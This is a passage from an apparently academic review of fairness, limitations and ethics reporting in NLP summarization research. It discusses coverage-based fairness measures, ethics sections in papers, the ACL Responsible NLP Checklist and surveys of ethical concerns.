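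Researchers need to decide what fairness means when a system summarizes many opinions at once. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, worked with product reviews labelled by sentiment and tweets labelled by ideology or stance. They estimated how well a summary covers each document, then compared the average coverage of each group, such as negative reviews, with the average for all documents. They did this for single summaries and for whole collections, which can give different results. If a system over-represents praise for one product and complaints for the next, both summaries are unfair, but the errors cancel out over the collection.

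Li and colleagues then trained three models to prefer fairer summaries. For Llama 3.1, the imbalance in single summaries fell from 5.14 to 4.53 on their scale, and the imbalance over whole collections fell from 1.30 to 0.50. They also asked crowd workers to compare 30 pairs of summaries, one from their method and one from a standard training method. The workers judged theirs fairer in 18 pairs and less fair in nine, though they agreed with each other only moderately. The measure assumes that every document deserves equal coverage, so a view that appears in a tenth of the tweets should get about a tenth of the attention. A reader who wants both sides of a debate covered equally would need a different measure.

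Results may not carry over from one kind of text to another. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) measured which speakers a debate summary leaves out or misrepresents, much as in Liu's example of the female employees in a meeting. They found bias related to speaking order and reduced it by splitting summarization into simpler extraction and aggregation steps. But *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of political bias in news summaries, reports that the position of demographic information in the input had no systematic effect on fairness. The two studies used different measures, so the kind of text may not fully explain the difference.

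Researchers also disagree about how much such bias matters. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) combined 12 bias tests into one score, weighting each by the harm that bias could do. They gave news summarization a weight of one, compared with three for medical and legal uses, on the grounds that news readers can usually consult other sources. That is reasonable for many readers, but less so for a person wrongly accused in a headline. Mekky and colleagues accept that some uses may need a different weight. Rickman's care records are a clear example, because a social worker may rely on the summary to avoid reading decades of notes.

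## Writing about limitations and ethical concerns

No evaluation covers everything, so readers also depend on authors to describe the limitations of their work. Liu and colleagues found that about 63% of the 333 summarization papers did not discuss limitations. Only 45 papers (14%) had a section or paragraph on ethics. These were more common in papers that contributed datasets (19 of 92, or about 20%) than in those that contributed systems (23 of 224, or about 10%).

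Summarization researchers were not unusual in this. Benotti and Blackburn (2022), in *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers*, searched the 572 long papers from ACL 2021, one of the field's largest conferences, for section titles such as "Ethical Considerations". They found such sections in 90 papers (15.7%), and the share rose to 23.3% at ACL 2022. The comparison is rough, because Liu and colleagues also counted single paragraphs and covered three years in which the practice was spreading.

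### What the ethics sections contain

About 62% of the 45 sections deal with data. Twenty-one cover access and copyright (for instance, by noting that the data are public), 13 cover privacy, and 11 cover bias. Most mentions of bias are just a phrase, such as "political bias", and only three papers go into more detail.

Authors wrote less about the harm a bad summary could do. They discuss factuality in 17 of the 45 sections but name a resulting harm in only six. Four of these concern misinformation or bad influence in news, one concerns poor decisions after company meetings, and one concerns doctors who misread medical evidence. In the other 11, authors warn that the system makes factual errors, or call factuality an open problem, but say little or nothing about who might suffer. In three papers, authors do warn that their models are not ready for use.

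Authors more often treated errors in summaries as technical limitations than as ethical concerns. Of the 122 papers that discuss their own limitations, about 24% mention factuality, 20 mention linguistic qualities such as coherence, and 12 mention the selection or coverage of information. One paper reports that its system can confuse the victim of a crime with the suspect, which is as much an ethical problem as a technical one. Liu and colleagues found no ethics section that treated poor coverage or poor language as an ethical concern. Yet a medical summary that omits an allergy may endanger the patient even if every sentence in it is true.

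These sections mainly discuss people as paid annotators (13 papers), as people whose privacy the data might affect (13), or as users who will benefit (15). Authors seldom considered how the system could harm these people. Three papers call for human oversight, and two of those identify who would provide it. One proposes that its system should assist a human scribe, not replace one. Liu and colleagues point out that oversight may add to the work a summarizer is supposed to reduce, and that some people are better placed to provide it. For example, a scribe who heard the conversation could spot an invented detail that someone who sees only the summary would probably miss.

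### Asking how the work could cause harm

Liu and colleagues recommend that authors examine the assumptions behind their intended use context and their choice of evaluation. They also advise authors to read earlier work on the harms of language technology, such as stereotyping, hate speech and misinformation, and to address ethical issues that other summarization researchers have already raised, such as the risk of misgendering people.

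In the thesis, Liu returns to the five questions about use and evaluation and asks what could go wrong with each answer:

- **Users (Q1).** Could the system harm the people it is supposed to help? A tool for saving time might instead tire its users, who must keep deciding whether to trust it.
- **Other stakeholders (Q2).** Could it harm anyone else, and how?
- **Misuse (Q1 and Q3).** What would happen if other people used it, if someone used it for another purpose, or if it received documents it cannot handle?
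- **Weak proxies (Q4).** What would happen if the measured criteria were poor substitutes for the intended benefit? What would a summary that failed one criterion, or several at once, do to its readers?
- **Weak evidence (Q5).** Do the evaluation methods lack support? Do any poor results reveal a failure that could affect stakeholders?

Liu also encourages authors to look for a remedy for each problem, such as information that would help users avoid accidentally misusing the system.

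### An example from meeting summaries

Zhong and colleagues introduced a dataset of meeting transcripts in *QMSum* (2021). Annotators wrote summaries to answer queries, such as why one participant disagreed with another. The product meetings rarely contained explicit information about gender, but the annotators tended to call speakers "he".

Liu and colleagues consider this one of the three papers that discuss data bias in some detail, but still find the discussion vague. It does not explain which stereotypes the habit might reproduce, or whether a system trained on the data might represent some speakers' views unequally or attribute them to the wrong people.

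That is a fair criticism, but the review doesn't mention that Zhong and colleagues told annotators to replace pronouns with roles such as "Project Manager" and "Marketing", so nobody had to guess a speaker's gender. Few of the 45 sections contain as much as their ethics section. In it, they also describe an intended use (helping company staff follow meetings), warn that false summaries could lead to bad decisions, mention possible political bias in the committee meetings, and call for strict supervision of any model trained on a company's internal meetings.

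Liu's prompts would extend the discussion, starting with the speakers. If a woman suggests a cheaper design and the summary reads "He suggested a cheaper design," a colleague who missed the meeting might credit a man on the team. Role labels remove this error from the reference summaries, but a language model could still write "he" because of what it learned from other text. Zhong and colleagues had ten graduate students check 100 generated summaries for agreement with the meeting and relevance to the query, but not for pronouns.

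The same check is also relevant to the prompt about users. The students found factual inconsistencies in 74% of the summaries, and 31% had nothing to do with the query. These were 2021 models, but staff who relied on them would have needed to keep checking the transcript, which could take more time than the summaries saved. As for misuse, a manager might use the summaries to judge who contributes most, and a missing or wrongly credited idea could then affect someone's promotion.

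The prompt about proxies applies to ROUGE, which Zhong and colleagues used to compare models. A wrong pronoun or role in a summary would barely lower its ROUGE score. A better test would count statements credited to the wrong person and compare the rates for men and women. But participants' gender is rarely clear from the product transcripts, so the researchers would have to ask them or stage new meetings. An ethics section could report that gap as a limitation even if the team had no money to close it.

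### What conferences require

Most authors whose papers were reviewed did not have to discuss limitations or ethical concerns. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) adopted a code of ethics in March 2020, according to its North American conference, NAACL (2021). EMNLP, another ACL conference, was the first to refer to the code in its call for papers. EMNLP (2020) asked authors to discuss any ethical issues that their papers might raise, and reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. The following year's call, EMNLP's *Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2021), allowed extra space for this discussion. Including it remained optional, but the conference would not accept papers that dealt with sensitive data or tasks and ignored the ethical issues.

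EMNLP 2022 made a section titled "Limitations" compulsory. The section did not count towards the page limit, and the conference rejected papers that lacked one without reviewing them. ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review system that ACL conferences now share, has required the section since its December 2023 cycle. A section on ethics is still optional.

Authors must also complete the Responsible NLP Checklist. For each question that applies, they answer "yes" and point to part of the paper, or answer "no" and explain why. All authors must say whether they describe the paper's limitations and discuss potential risks. In its guidance on risks, which resembles Liu's prompts, ACL Rolling Review asks authors to consider what happens when the technology works, when it gives wrong results and when people misuse it. It accepts a "no" with a good reason and promises to instruct reviewers not to penalise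 honesty about limitations.

Requiring an ethics section does not ensure that it contains anything useful. Benotti and Blackburn read the 90 ethics sections from ACL 2021 and found that 74% described benefits, 52% described potential harms and 23% described harms to vulnerable groups. A fifth did none of these, and most of those were what they call disclaimers, such as statements that the work carries no risk or that the crowd workers were paid fairly. They see nothing wrong with a disclaimer in itself, but worry that supervisors will teach students to write one by formula. They doubt that forcing authors to add a section is useful.

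Liu and colleagues are more hopeful about ethics review, in which a committee examines papers that the ordinary reviewers have flagged. Of the 90 papers, 48 went through it.

| Content of the ethics section | With ethics review | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 78% | 72% |
| Harms | 69% | 43% |
| Harms to vulnerable groups | 38% | 12% |

Benotti and Blackburn suggest that the review may help researchers think more deeply. But reviewers probably flag papers on riskier subjects, which have more harms to discuss. The committee also made 28 acceptances conditional on changes, so some authors may have added a paragraph only to get published. Comparing each paper before and after its review would help separate these explanations.

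Committees have seldom rejected papers on ethical grounds since the first year. The ACL Ethics Committee's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* lists six such rejections among 15 reviewed papers at EMNLP 2020, four among 113 at NAACL 2021, and none at ACL 2021.

### Are authors just ticking boxes?

In June 2025, ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that the conference would publish the checklist of every accepted paper. The organisers argued that this would improve transparency, and that authors might think more carefully if they knew others would see their answers. The idea had some precedent, as the ACL Rolling Review call for papers refers to resuming publication, and researchers had already compiled a dataset of checklists from ACL 2023.

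Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 3,214 of the published checklists, 1,809 from the main track and 1,405 from Findings, a second track for accepted papers. In the main track, 53% of authors reported no discussion of risks. Jinnath and Zhao also examined 2,074 cases in which main-track authors answered "no" and owed an explanation. In 44.9% of these cases, the explanation was empty or no more than ten words long. They conclude that many authors comply only superficially.

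The question on risks is whether the paper discusses them, so a "no" is not a claim that none exist, although Jinnath and Zhao describe the 53% who did not answer "yes" as dismissing risks. When they assess explanations, they count only 223 "no" answers to this question, about 12% of main-track papers, so most of the 53% probably chose "not applicable". Some of those authors may have been avoiding the question, but according to the official guidance, many papers are expected to be foundational research with no particular application. Fewer than 47% may have discussed risks, because some authors who answered "yes" pointed to a limitations section that covers only technical details.

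Word count is a crude measure of an explanation, as Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge. Their appendix gives "The artifacts are used with their original license" as an example of an explanation, but that sentence has eight words and would fail their test. A long answer can also be evasive. The 213 empty explanations, about 10% of the total, are less open to dispute. That is a poor result for a form whose instructions call for a reason, but much less alarming than 44.9%.

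The study gives inconsistent figures for how many checklists contain a contradiction, such as an author denying any use of data, code or models but then claiming to have documented them. The figure in the abstract is 6% of all checklists, but the figures in the body are 15.5% for the main track (281 of 1,809) and 18.1% for Findings. Jinnath and Zhao do not explain the 6%, and no average of the two tracks could produce it, so the figures in the body are safer to use. They are evidence that authors fill in the form carelessly, though those authors may still have taken care over the research.

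The study partly supports the organisers. Publication brought transparency, since outsiders could not otherwise have counted the blank answers. It is unknown whether it also made authors more careful, because Jinnath and Zhao looked at only one conference and had no unpublished checklists for comparison. The timing also makes EMNLP 2025 a weak test. Authors complete the checklist when they submit a paper for review, but the announcement was aimed at those about to commit a paper to the conference, which is a later step. Jinnath and Zhao believe authors knew their answers would be public, but some may have written them before the announcement.

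Jinnath and Zhao suggest that the form block contradictory answers and reject empty explanations, which would be easy improvements. They also propose a minimum word count, but researchers could respond by writing longer excuses. Their request that reviewers look harder at answers about risk seems more promising, because a reviewer can judge whether "not applicable" is reasonable for a particular paper.

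### Which concerns authors raise

The largest collection of ethics statements from across NLP is EthiCon, which Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2025) built from 1,580 statements in the ACL Anthology and describe in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*. They found 480 statements in 3,357 articles from 2022 and 1,100 in 4,691 articles from 2023, a rise from about 14% to 23% of articles. Their automatic search may have missed some statements.

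Most statements contained disclaimers, and over a third of the papers identified no ethical concern. A disclaimer can be reasonable, as when Karamolegkou and colleagues end their own ethics statement by saying that they foresee no major risks from their study of published statements and a voluntary survey. The most frequent concerns were bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxicity and environmental impact. Concern about misinformation became more common in 2023, possibly because language models had become more widely available.

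Karamolegkou and colleagues also surveyed 200 people, whom they divided into professionals (including advanced users) and regular users of language technology. The two groups were similarly worried about bias and misinformation. Regular users worried slightly more about privacy, misuse and toxicity, and professionals worried more about the environment.

The differences were larger when people described their concerns in their own words. Regular users brought up losing jobs, depending too much on AI, thinking less critically and losing control of the models. About a quarter of the non-professionals mentioned unemployment. The paper gives 0.1% for professionals, which would be less than one person, so the correct figure is probably 10%. The same sentence gives ten of 1,580 statements as under 0.006%, but the share is about 0.6%.

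This does not prove that researchers neglect the public's fears. The survey asked about language technology in general, while an ethics statement concerns one paper. Someone who worries about unemployment may not think a better parser will cause it. The participants were also mostly aged 20 to 40, and Karamolegkou and colleagues recruited them through social media, mailing lists and other online platforms.

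The lack of discussion about jobs is hard to dismiss in summarization research. Saving labour was the benefit that authors in the review most often promised users, and some of the research aims to replace part of the work people do. A hospital or company might use the time saved to lighten its staff's workload or to employ fewer people. Liu's prompt about harm to intended users covers this case, and an author who has already named those users can raise it in a sentence or two.
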